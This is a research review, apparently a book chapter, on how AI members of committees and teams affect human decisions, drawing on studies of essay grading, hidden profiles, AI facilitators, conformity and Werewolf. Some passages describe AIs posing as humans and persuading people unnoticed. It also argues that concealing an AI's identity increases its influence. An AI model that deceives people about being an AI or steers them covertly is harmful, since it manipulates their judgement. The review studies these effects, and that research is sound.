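Professionals usually argue before they vote, unlike the students in the bridge experiment. In each of the ten essay committees that Zheng and colleagues ran, two English teachers and an AI argued and voted.

Eighteen of the 20 teachers worked in Chinese middle schools and two at a university. Fifteen had taught for four years or less, and three for more than 20. The essays were stories about patience written by American seventh-graders. Zheng and colleagues picked essays with similar official scores so the ranking would not be obvious.

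### Four steps to a ranking

The committees met by video call and followed the nominal group technique, in which members form their own opinions before they hear anyone else's. It has four steps: silent review, sharing, discussion and a vote. The AI, AESER (Automated Essay Scorer), took part in all four steps, but a trained model did some of its work and a hidden researcher did the rest.

In the silent review, each teacher had 15 minutes to read the essays, score them for content, organisation, style and language conventions, and rank them. AESER's scores came entirely from the model, a neural network trained on about a thousand essays that people had already graded. The model's overall scores had an agreement of 0.815 with the human graders' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This was as good as the best systems of the time.

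Members then presented their rankings in random order, with up to three minutes each. AESER's presentation included the sentences that had most raised or lowered each essay's score and indicated when the model was uncertain. Zheng and colleagues measured this uncertainty by training five versions of the network and checking whether the range of scores for one essay overlapped with the range for another. They added the uncertainty reports after students in a pilot study complained that AESER sounded like an answer key. The hidden researcher started AESER's presentation, but its content came from the model.

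The hidden researcher did much more in the 15-minute discussion. He listened to the teachers, worked out what kind of question they were asking and about which essay, and entered this on a control panel. Software then put the model's scores and sentences into a template and read the answer aloud. If no template fitted, AESER said it didn't know. The software also generated questions for AESER to ask, based on differences between AESER's scores and a teacher's. The researcher chose one when the group had been silent for about five seconds.

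Finally, the members voted separately. AESER voted for its original ranking regardless of the teachers' arguments, except that it could swap two essays it was unsure about. If the teachers disagreed with it about those essays, it asked them whether to swap the two and did so only if both said yes.

A real machine produced the opinions, but a person did the listening for it. The study is therefore good evidence of how teachers treat a machine's judgement, but weaker evidence of how well a machine of that time could have taken part unaided.

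### What the vote counts show

Nine of the ten committees ended with the ranking AESER had initially proposed. In the tenth, the teachers suggested a change, AESER accepted it, and the vote was unanimous. Eleven teachers had first disagreed with AESER's ranking, and seven of them switched to it.

AESER may have been less persuasive than these numbers suggest. Exactly one teacher agreed with AESER from the start in seven groups, and the counts imply that both did in an eighth. AESER's ranking therefore had a majority in eight groups before the discussion, which raised the total only to nine.

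The study also had no committees without an AI, so it can't show how many of the seven would have changed their ranking after talking only to their colleague. Two teachers who disagree will sometimes settle their differences in a 15-minute talk anyway. One of the teachers who credited their colleague said that AESER had never made a point that persuaded him directly, whereas the other teacher had explained why an essay suited the topic. Nine of the 20 teachers described themselves as confident and not easily swayed.

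But the direction of the changes suggests that AESER influenced the teachers. In five of the seven divided groups, the teacher who disagreed with AESER gave way completely. If both teachers had been equally likely to give way, the probability of this happening in all five groups would have been about 3%. In the other two groups, the dissenting teacher moved closer to AESER's ranking without adopting it.

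Another possible explanation is that the model's ranking was easier to defend because it had learned from human graders. The teacher who agreed with it may then have had the better arguments even without AESER's support. Committees with no AI, or with an AI that proposed random rankings, would have helped to separate these explanations.

The other two teachers' switches are harder to explain by a colleague's influence, because neither teacher in their groups had started with AESER's ranking. They may have been responding to AESER, or they may have reached the same ranking by talking with their colleagues.

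Some dissenters said they were unsettled when AESER and their colleague agreed. A teacher with 18 years' experience still disagreed after hearing her colleague, but began to doubt herself when she saw that AESER's ranking matched her colleague's. Half of the teachers said that AESER's training on about a thousand essays made it more credible. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this made the dissenter feel outnumbered by more than two to one, as if the training data represented many other graders. Dissenters rated AESER as more "powerful" than their colleagues did, at 3.57 against 2.43 on a seven-point scale, but each group had only seven people and their ratings varied widely.

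Zheng and colleagues call this a possible conformity effect, in which a minority tends to follow the majority. The dissenters may have treated the agreement as evidence (informational influence) or given in to social pressure (normative influence), but it isn't possible to tell from the interviews which happened.

The teachers also made some of AESER's arguments for it. In one group, a teacher could not see why AESER had rated a certain sentence negatively. Her colleague explained that the student had defined patience there, and that AESER must have thought the definition was poor. AESER had only calculated that the sentence lowered the score. Six teachers offered interpretations like this, so when a teacher found the case for AESER's ranking convincing, that case may have come from a teacher rather than from AESER.

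### Why the teachers found AESER rigid

All but one teacher disagreed with the statement that the decision would have been better without AESER. Twelve said they valued its questions, which made them check their reasoning. In four groups, teachers said it had pointed out something important that they had missed.

Several teachers also liked that AESER had no place in the staff hierarchy. In their usual meetings, teachers sometimes defended their own students, and one teacher estimated that senior colleagues' views carried "probably above 90%" of the weight in the final decision. An AI has no career to protect, so it can safely disagree with a senior teacher. The study couldn't test whether this makes decisions fairer, because most teachers were paired with someone of similar experience.

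The complaints were about the discussion. When two teachers disagreed, one asked AESER what it thought of both their views, but it had no template for that question. Another pair, arguing about whether an essay was off-topic, asked AESER about the essay's content and got a list of key sentences, which didn't answer the question. AESER could not use terms teachers rely on, such as "climax" or "colloquial language", and its own questions often had little to do with what the group was discussing. The researcher had waited for a silence before inserting a question about organization, but one teacher assumed AESER had asked it because it heard the word "organization".

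Above all, AESER did not seem to take the others' views into account. One teacher complained that it stated its position in the first round and then hardly changed it. In the survey, teachers reported feeling less heard by AESER than by the other teacher and getting along with it less well. Both differences were statistically significant.

Teachers distrusted AESER partly because they misunderstood how it scored essays. It explained its scores by quoting sentences, so they concluded that it judged essays one sentence at a time. One teacher worried that it would reward weak students who memorise a few impressive phrases. The network actually combined all the sentences into a judgement of the whole essay.

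Eight of the 20 teachers explicitly supported giving AESER an equal vote, and five strongly opposed it, even when the interviewers raised what such an AI might become. Others wanted its vote to count for less, or wanted to observe it for a long time first. Zheng and colleagues also report that 11 teachers preferred AESER as an assistant, but the statement those teachers agreed with, "AESER works like our assistant", could equally describe how AESER had behaved.

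Three of the five opponents doubted that an AI could fully match a teacher. Another said that if an AI scored essays differently from her, she would feel less in control of her own teaching. The fifth said that people who are in awe of data will already follow the AI, so also giving it a vote would leave it with more power than a human member. Better technology would not resolve that last objection and might strengthen it.

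### Have language models solved the problem?

A current language model could easily handle much of what AESER got wrong. It could identify off-topic essays, discuss an essay's climax, compare two teachers' arguments and revise its ranking, so complaints about templates and vague answers are mostly out of date.

Knowing when to speak is still difficult for AI, especially in spoken conversation. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent that joined video calls and could speak without being prompted, and tested it with 18 pairs of people in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*. They note that delays and interruptions still make spoken systems awkward to use, and that even the most advanced ones follow simple turn-taking rules that don't suit conversations among several people.

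The pairs used the agent in three ways. It could sit at a virtual table with them and speak at any time, wait outside until they invited it in, or stay in a private room where each person consulted it alone. At the table, pairs cooperated more and examined its contributions more critically. But they also felt obliged by politeness to respond to it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When people consulted it privately, they used it to support their own side and didn't notice its attempts to persuade them, because those attempts sounded like agreement.

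Teachers could easily leave AESER out of the conversation, and some said it had no presence. People seem to find it harder to ignore an agent that talks fluently. A fluent AI could therefore more realistically take an equal part in the discussion, but it could also have more than an equal say before anyone votes. Johnson and colleagues did not test this because they studied discussion rather than voting.

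A voting member can also be too flexible. An AI that changed its ranking whenever a teacher objected would be pleasant to work with, but its vote would mostly repeat the teacher's. AESER's inflexibility annoyed people but kept its vote independent of theirs.

### When each member knows something different

Everyone in the essay committees read the same three essays, but in many real teams, members know different things and need to combine what they know before they vote. Researchers study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group must choose the best of several options. Every member knows some of the facts, but only some members know the rest. The facts each member starts with favour a wrong option, and only the full set shows which option is right.

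Majority voting does badly in this situation because the members' errors are correlated by design. Another member with a similar share of the facts adds another vote for a wrong option. Members have to exchange information before voting, and groups are often poor at this. They spend too much time on facts everyone already has and stick to their initial preferences.

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 student teams to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each rival had four strengths and six weaknesses. Everyone knew Gamma's weaknesses and the rivals' strengths, but knowledge of most of Gamma's strengths and all of the rivals' weaknesses was divided among the members. Before the discussion, only about 23% of the students preferred Gamma.

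Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex that knew all the facts. In the rest, Alex replaced one of the three people and knew only what that person would have known. Teams did not know how much information Alex had.

| Team | What Alex knew | Teams | Chose Gamma | Share of the scattered facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | No AI | 25 | 28.0% | 39% |
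| Three people and Alex | All the facts | 28 | 67.9% | 79% |
| Two people and Alex | One member's share | 28 | 28.6% | 58% |

Zercher and colleagues introduced Alex as part of the team, but it had no vote. The students talked face to face for up to 30 minutes, consulted Alex by typing on a laptop, and then reported which candidate their group had chosen. Alex therefore had the decision rights of an adviser. The students also saw it as more of a tool (4.17 on a five-point scale) than a team member (2.42).

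The fully informed Alex made a large difference, but it had the unusual advantage of instructions that contained every fact about the candidates and the rule for comparing them. It recommended Gamma, so a team could have succeeded just by accepting the recommendation, but about a third of the teams still chose someone else.

The teams with the partly informed Alex come closer to an equal partnership, because Alex had the same kind of incomplete information as everyone else. These teams did no better than three people. They discussed at length the facts that only Alex knew, but this did not lead them to Gamma. Zercher and colleagues think the students distrusted these facts because nobody else could confirm them. Trust in Alex was indeed lower in these teams (3.21 on a five-point scale) than in the teams whose Alex knew everything (3.47).

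However, all-human teams failed just as often, so distrust of AI may not be the main problem. The students also had good reason to doubt the partly informed Alex, since its share of the facts led it to recommend a wrong candidate. They rejected its advice 59% of the time. Their mistake was falling back on their own first choices instead of combining Alex's facts with theirs. Eight teams with the partly informed Alex chose Gamma, and each included someone who had preferred Gamma from the start.

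The comparison with all-human teams is also imprecise. With only 25 teams in one group and 28 in the other, the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Alex ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones, and mostly waited for someone to type to it. A more capable AI might have realised that its information was incomplete and asked the students for theirs.

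### An AI that runs the discussion without a vote

In two large experiments, language models were assigned to be facilitators, whose job is to ask people what they know. In both, the AI had no vote and no information about the options, so it could not have known the right answer.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, each with five decision makers. The groups had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, and some had another participant as facilitator. In the rest, the language model GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds, asking quiet members to contribute and keeping track of each city's pros and cons.

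Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. The AI named a particular person in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Some participants said this got quiet people talking, and others felt singled out.

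The extra information did not lead to better decisions. The best city was chosen by 23% of groups with the AI facilitator, 30% with a human facilitator, 21% with the single message and 31% with no help. These differences were not statistically significant.

Alsobay and colleagues also worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had counted the good and bad points raised in its discussion. The best city would have won in 63% of groups with the AI facilitator and 60% of groups without one. So most groups had mentioned enough facts to get the answer right, and the larger problem was how they used them. Everyone's starting information favoured the same wrong city, and facts about that city were most strongly linked to the final choice.

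A different voting rule would not have helped much either. Only 27 of the 281 groups had a split vote at the end, so most of the groups that chose wrongly did so unanimously. An AI's extra vote for the right city would not have changed the outcome in those groups unless the AI had also persuaded people before they voted.

A newer experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. In it, 414 people in 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate was 32.6% without help and 56.5% with an AI facilitator, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

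Whenever someone posted a message, this facilitator, which used GPT-5, rated how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative if the group was agreeing too quickly. It had no fixed schedule and stepped in only if one of these options scored above 70 out of 100. If anyone posted while it was preparing a message, it discarded the message and started again. In a text chat, this deals with much of the bad timing that teachers complained about in AESER.

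Córdova and colleagues think the design of their facilitator may explain why it succeeded where the earlier one did not. Its arguments for alternatives target the rush to agree, which Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator did not address. But the experiments also differed in other ways, any of which could account for part of the difference in results. Córdova and colleagues' participants started with different favourites, which gave them a reason to compare what they knew. They also knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and they earned a bonus for agreeing on that candidate, whereas the people choosing a city received a flat payment. The newer experiment also used smaller groups and a stronger model.

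The two experiments also measured success differently. Alsobay and colleagues used the majority's choice, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, and part of their advantage may have come from persuading the third member when the other two were already right. This fits the results for private facilitation, which raised the success rate without significantly increasing how many privately held facts members shared about the right candidate. The gain might therefore be smaller for a committee that decides by majority vote.

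How much a group likes its AI is a poor guide to whether the AI is helping. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people took part in a charity allocation task. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants still preferred the discussions that had it. The more talkative models left less room for people's own messages, yet participants liked the least talkative model least.

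AESER voted and also did some of a facilitator's work. It did not need a vote to ask the questions that teachers valued, so a committee could keep those questions and leave the decision to the teachers.

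## How much does an AI member sway the people it decides with?

The results from the essay committees don't show whether dissenting teachers gave way to evidence (informational influence) or to social pressure (normative influence). Both make votes less independent. But informational influence depends on how accurate people think the others are, so it can improve a decision when people judge that accuracy well. Normative influence pulls people towards the group whether or not the group is likely to be right.

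*The power of social influence* describes the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiments on group pressure. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants also gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time. In 44 close replications, the average error rate was 25%. Since anyone could see the right answer, researchers usually attribute these errors to normative influence.

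Machines could sway people who were unsure, but they seldom got adults to accept an obviously wrong answer. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* reports that adults resisted robots' wrong answers in many studies, although children under ten tended to go along with them. When researchers separated normative influence (pressure to fit in) from informational influence (relying on others' answers as evidence), humans exerted more normative influence than machines, while humans, robots and computers had similar informational influence.

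### Weighing a human's opinion against an AI's

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of influence in one task. They asked 60 people in the United States to play an assistant doctor deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, a bowel disease. In each of 52 cases, participants saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, labelled as coming from human or AI clinicians. They then chose a disease and estimated how likely they were to be right. The clinicians were fictional, and participants never interacted with them.

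Participants knew that every symptom and every diagnosis was right 66.7% of the time, so the correct level of confidence is easy to calculate. Both diseases start out equally likely. A cue that is right two thirds of the time is twice as likely to point to the patient's real disease as to the other one. Each cue for appendicitis therefore doubles the odds of appendicitis, and each cue for diverticulitis halves them. Opposing cues cancel out, so only the lead matters:

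- With a lead of one cue, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67.
- With a lead of two, they are 4 to 1, or 0.80.
- With a lead of three, they are 8 to 1, or 0.89.

Someone who cared only about the evidence would give equal weight to a human's diagnosis and an AI's, so Zhong and colleagues treated any extra weight given to one kind of adviser as normative influence.

Participants chose the likelier disease in 90% of cases where it had a lead of three, and their confidence tracked the evidence about equally well whether it came from humans or AIs. But Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a study of this size could rule out only a large difference between the two.

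The preference for humans appeared when the evidence was the same but the humans and AIs had swapped sides. When one human chose the disease the symptom indicated and two AIs chose the other, participants sided with the symptom 69% of the time. When one AI chose the indicated disease and two humans chose the other, they did so 57% of the time. Across all such comparisons, participants sided with the symptom 84% of the time with human support and 78% with AI support.

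When two advisers agreed with the symptom and nobody disagreed, participants followed the symptom 89% of the time, whether the advisers were humans or AIs. Zhong and colleagues think adviser type made no difference because confidence was already too high to rise further. But this was also the only comparison without an opposing adviser, so the preference may appear mainly when people have to side with an AI against a human.

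To measure the preference more precisely, Zhong and colleagues estimated how much each kind of cue moved people's confidence. Leaving out a small general bias towards appendicitis, their model is

log odds of appendicitis = (w₁s + w₂h + w₃a) × log 2

The variable s is +1 if the symptom points to appendicitis and −1 if it points away from it. The variables h and a are the number of diagnoses for appendicitis minus the number against it, among the humans and the AIs respectively. A weight of 1 means that people use a cue exactly as probability theory recommends. The estimated weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for a human's diagnosis and 0.87 for an AI's.

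The gap between the human and AI weights was statistically significant but small in practice. Starting from even odds, a typical participant's confidence would rise to 67% after one human diagnosis, 65% after one AI diagnosis, and 73% after seeing the symptom alone. If two AI diagnoses both contradicted the symptom, the participant would favor the AIs' answer with only 56% confidence, when the evidence justified 67%. Individuals varied widely around these averages.

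Zhong and colleagues conclude that humans exert more normative influence than AIs. However, the weight of 1.00 means that participants gave human advice exactly the weight its accuracy warranted, while they gave AI advice too little. Some may not have believed the stated accuracy or may have suspected that several AIs would make the same mistakes. The advisers were fictional and could not approve or disapprove of anyone, so the task left out most of what makes it uncomfortable to disagree with a group.

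In the second study, 50 people judged 72 cases in which the advisers' accuracy varied. Three AIs disagreed with one human, or three humans with one AI, and bar charts showed each adviser's accuracy. A cue that is right with probability p multiplies the odds of the diagnosis it supports by p/(1 − p). In one case, three AIs that were each 65% accurate chose diverticulitis, while a human and a symptom that were each 55% accurate pointed to appendicitis. The odds of diverticulitis were therefore about 6.4 to 1.5, a probability of 81%.

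This time the preference for humans disappeared. Human and AI advice each had a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.72 for the symptom. Zhong and colleagues suggest that people paid less attention to who was advising them once they had accuracy figures to compare.

But participants also gave everything they saw much less weight than it deserved. With a weight of 0.30, three AIs that are each right 70% of the time would raise confidence from 50% to only 68%, when the evidence would justify 93%. Participants chose the likelier disease 68% of the time when its probability was 56%, and no more often when it was 99%. They may therefore have given equal weights more out of confusion than out of equal respect.

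Participants' choices also depended on the advisers' accuracy. They followed the three advisers about 75% of the time when each of the three was more accurate than the single adviser, and about 32% of the time when each was less accurate. Siding with the more accurate single adviser was often sensible, because one adviser with an accuracy of 70% is slightly more likely to be right than three with an accuracy of 55%.

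### When several AIs agree

People who are told that an AI is right 65% of the time have an explicit reason to listen to it. Usually people have to guess how reliable an AI is, and agreement between AIs is one of the few clues they have. An early study, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), tested whether a group of AI agents could exert both kinds of influence on a person's opinions. Tsuchiya and Baba report in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) that participants in that study treated the agents as search or calculation tools and did not take their agreement as a sign of reliability. But the 2024 study was about social issues, where no answer is clearly correct.

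Tsuchiya and Baba used questions with known answers. In their main study, 260 people in Japan predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone wanted a second date. Each participant judged 50 cases from one of these tasks. For each case, they made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, then made a final prediction. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and a language model explained its predictions. Before seeing advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

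People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, and people did not consistently switch to the panel's majority answer more often when the panel was larger.

The level of agreement among the AIs mattered much more. The table shows how often people switched to the AI majority's answer after first disagreeing with it. The "lead" is the number of AIs in the majority minus the number on the other side.

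| AI panel | Lead | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People switched less often when they saw more dissent among the AIs, even when the majority led by the same number of votes. If the AIs' errors were independent, panels with the same lead would provide equally strong evidence, so a single AI should be as convincing as a 3–2 majority, and three unanimous AIs as convincing as a 4–1 majority.

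This may be partly reasonable. The AIs were trained on the same data, so their errors were probably correlated. A 3–2 split may also show that a case is hard, which a single AI's answer does not. But participants' accuracy after seeing a 3–2 split was not significantly better than before.

Unanimous AIs were usually right, so following them generally helped. But when three AIs were unanimously wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on the reoffending task and 32% on the dating task. These figures come from few cases per person and varied widely. It would be unfair to compare them with Asch's results, which look better, because Asch's participants could see the right answer and these participants could only guess.

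Tsuchiya and Baba argue that participants were both weighing evidence and giving in to social pressure. Some participants wrote that repeated opinions felt pressuring, but average ratings of how pushy the AIs seemed were only between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, and that one result could easily be chance.

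Another 88 participants saw panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. These human-like features made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or how often they followed the AIs. Earlier studies had suggested that robots and avatars need such features to exert normative influence, so this result also suggests that most of the AIs' influence was informational.

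Experts may be harder to mislead. In the quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, teams switched from their first answer 82% of the time when both AI teammates gave the correct one, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. In a review of recordings, agreement between AIs was the most common reason for changing an answer, at 55% of decisions, while confidence scores accounted for only 2%.

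Teams that started with the right answer abandoned it for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on the wrong one. Even the higher rate is far below the rates among Tsuchiya and Baba's participants. They were predicting whether strangers would reoffend, so they couldn't be sure of their answers in the way quiz players often can.

One AI's support could also make a team less willing to change its answer. When the players' wrong answer matched one AI's guess and the other AI was right, the players kept their answer 64.5% of the time. An AI can therefore affect a decision by reassuring people who are already wrong.

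### From advice to votes

In both of these studies the AIs only advised, so a person who resisted them could still make the final decision. When two AIs can outvote a human, their influence on the human's opinion can affect only later decisions or whether the vote looks unanimous.

Persuasion matters more in a committee of two humans and one AI, where an AI that disagrees with both humans can prevail only if one of them switches. With a single AI adviser, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched in 33% to 54% of disagreements, depending on the task. If two humans each switched that often, independently of each other, at least one would switch in 55% to 79% of cases, giving the AI's answer a majority.

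That is probably too high, because two people who know they agree have a reason to trust their answer. But voting may make it easier to give way, since a person with one vote of three carries less responsibility than one who decides alone.

Under parallel control, an AI can affect the result without persuading anyone. On the quiz's tossup questions, where players could mute an AI teammate, AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their attempts and humans in 20.0%. Teams were less likely to mute an AI that had recently been accurate.

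Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the AIs had stayed active. By that estimate, eight of the nine teams scored more tossup points by muting AIs, and together the teams gained 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained them. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Most came late, after an AI could already have lost points, and fewer came far too early. The estimates are uncertain because nobody can know whether a human would have answered a question that an AI got wrong first.

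### When AIs make up more of the group

One AI in a large group may have little effect, but several similar AIs can pull the group in the same direction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using a description game for 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, the game paired players at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape. Each player wrote a sentence describing it, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money.

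Each player controlled their own words, so the game is closer to parallel control. With no vote, any consensus had to emerge from many separate exchanges. Chen and colleagues measured consensus by the average similarity of the players' final descriptions, using software that compares the meaning of sentences.

| Share of AIs | Humans | AIs | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
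| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Consensus was slightly stronger with three AIs than with none, much weaker with eight or twelve, and strong again with eighteen. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. The three AIs seemed to move towards the humans' way of describing the shape, although three are too few to be sure. In the groups with more AIs, the humans moved further towards the AIs' language than the AIs moved towards the humans'. The AIs also had an advantage because their first descriptions were much more alike than the humans'.

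The groups with three and eighteen AIs reached similarly strong agreement on very different descriptions. Players in the groups with three AIs described the shape by what it resembled, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those in the groups with eighteen listed its geometric parts, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1, the use of comparisons with real things was 0.80 with three AIs and 0.05 with eighteen.

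The humans also agreed less with the group's final description when there were more AIs. When they looked back at individual exchanges, they were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. They were more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing, which Chen and colleagues describe as pressure to conform.

A simpler explanation is the payments. With eighteen AIs in the group, a human's next partner was an AI 78% of the time, so using the AIs' language was the best way to earn money. This differs from informational and normative influence, because the players were not looking for a correct answer and did not need anyone's approval. Committees might have a similar incentive to settle on something when they name a project, but they should not when they diagnose a patient.

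The finding that consensus rises and then falls also needs replication. Judging by the participant numbers, Chen and colleagues ran only one session at each share of AIs. Players in a session influence one another, so 24 players are not 24 independent observations, and one unusual group could change the shape of the curve. When the researchers ran another session with eight AIs, using a smaller model, consensus was 0.73 instead of 0.53. They attribute the difference to the smaller model's less consistent descriptions, but part of it could be ordinary variation between groups.

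The humans were students in China writing in English. Chen and colleagues had screened them for English proficiency, but some may still have adopted the AIs' wording because it seemed more fluent. This would matter less in a group working in its members' first language.

Testing several groups at each share of AI members would give a clearer answer. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) did this in a route-choice game with 20 players per room, running eight rooms each with 5, 10 and 15 AIs. People and AIs responded differently to the same warning. Adding AIs can therefore change a group's overall behaviour without influencing any of the humans, so researchers need to track the humans' choices separately.

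### One human among seven language models

Unlike the description game, the party game Werewolf includes a vote. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a version with eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The werewolves choose a victim each night. During the day, all surviving players discuss who the werewolves might be and then vote, and the player with the most votes is out. The other six players win if they remove both werewolves. The werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the others.

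In 20 of the games, one human played with seven language models, and every player's vote counted equally. The human's side won seven of the ten games when the human was on the good side and eight of the ten when the human was a werewolf. These results followed the same general pattern as games played only by language models, according to He and colleagues.

Ten games of each kind are too few to estimate win rates precisely, since eight wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate from about 44% to 97%. Winning is also weak evidence of influence, because a human can win by leading the group, following it or staying out of its way.

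In one published game record, the human, an ordinary villager, voted to remove player 8, who was a werewolf. Six of the eight players voted the same way, so player 8 would have lost the vote even without the human's. The human spoke sixth, after three others had drawn attention to player 8, and the record doesn't show whether the human followed them or reached the same conclusion alone. Asking players privately whom they suspected before and after the discussion would help show which.

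The games between language models suggest that an AI can be effective without being forceful. He et al. gave the models a questionnaire and scored their answers from accommodating to assertive. The more assertive models won 40% to 51% of their games, and the more accommodating ones won 54% to 57%. Accommodating models may also have been harder to spot when they played as werewolves. But the models differed in ability as well as style, so style may not explain the gap.

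### AI members in disguise

In all these studies, people knew that they were, or might be, dealing with AIs. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, hid this from participants. They placed 905 people in 572 groups of three, some of which contained one or two AIs posing as people. Everyone had an ordinary first name, and the AIs wrote casually and made occasional typing mistakes. Participants learned about the AIs only after the study.

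Each participant first worked alone on one of three tasks: ranking items for surviving a plane crash in the cold, deciding what a self-driving car should do when someone will be hurt, or inventing a film plot. They then discussed the task in a text chat for ten minutes and repeated it alone. The AIs took part in the discussion like everyone else, but there was no group vote, so they could affect the answers only through what they wrote.

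Some AIs had instructions to be supportive, agreeing with people and encouraging them, while others were told to be contrarian, questioning assumptions and raising objections. Participants could barely tell either kind from a person. They labelled 30.8% of the AIs as AI, but also 27.6% of the humans.

The AIs' manner still affected the groups. People grouped with contrarian AIs reported lower psychological safety than people in all-human groups, meaning they felt less able to take risks or raise problems without being punished. The drop was about 0.67 standard deviations with one contrarian AI and two humans, and 0.88 with two contrarian AIs and one human. Supportive AIs made no significant difference to psychological safety.

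Trained raters, who did not know which groups contained AIs, also scored the quality of the discussions. With two humans in the group, a supportive AI raised the score by 0.59 standard deviations and a contrarian one lowered it by 0.86. The raters scored the whole group's conversation, so these differences may partly reflect the AIs' messages rather than changes in what the humans wrote.

An unpleasant discussion did not always lead to worse answers. On the survival task, people in groups with one contrarian AI improved their rankings more than people in all-human groups did, as did people who each worked with two supportive AIs. On the other two tasks, no type of AI significantly affected individual improvement. A team that chose its AI members by how comfortable they made people feel might therefore reject a contrarian AI that would help.

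The effects on safety and discussion quality remained after Yan and colleagues controlled for how well people could detect AIs. But no group knew that it had an AI member, so the experiment cannot show how hiding the AI affected the results. It also had no human actors following the same instructions, so a person who spent ten minutes raising objections might have had the same effect.

Other evidence suggests that hiding an AI's identity would usually increase its influence. In Zhong and colleagues' first study, people gave slightly less weight to advice labelled as AI, and Chen and colleagues' players were generally less willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI. People who mistake two AIs for humans would also lack a reason to be cautious, because they wouldn't know that both may make the same mistakes if they run on the same model.

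## Do people trust and accept an AI as an equal?

People can follow an AI's advice without wanting it to have a vote. A manager might rely on an AI's sales forecasts every week and still object to giving it a vote that could help overrule the sales director. Another manager might enjoy working with an AI but never use its forecasts.

Research on trust in AI teammates covers several attitudes, and a person can hold one without the others. Liking an AI means wanting it as a partner. Reported trust is what people say about its competence, reliability or intentions. Reliance is acting on its output or leaving part of the work to it. Accepting an equal vote means agreeing that the AI's vote should count as much as one's own, even when that means losing. In the essay committees, more teachers valued AESER's questions than explicitly supported giving it an equal vote.

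### Two early examples of equal partnership

Zheng and colleagues wrote that equal partnerships existed mainly in game-like settings, citing two studies as examples. Both studies involved parallel control and used AI from before ChatGPT.

The older one, *Left Them 4 Dead* (2017), is about cooperative shooting games, in which people fight alongside human or software-controlled teammates. The software teammates move and shoot without anyone's approval. Wehbe and colleagues investigated whether believing a teammate to be human or software matters to players. To reduce bias, they deceived players and did not tell them which condition they were in.

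Players cared whether their teammates were human, though they could not always tell. Interviews suggested that believing a teammate was human could make the game more enjoyable. If so, whether people accept an AI depends partly on how it is labelled, regardless of how it behaves. The label also affected earnings in the later bargaining experiment, where players earned less when the screen labelled them "AI".

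In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues (2022) put people in three-member teams with one AI, two AIs or none. The teams worked in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which members respond to emergencies by allocating scarce resources before time runs out. The researchers studied shared mental models, which are team members' common understanding of the task and each other's roles. A team with good shared models can coordinate without discussing every step.

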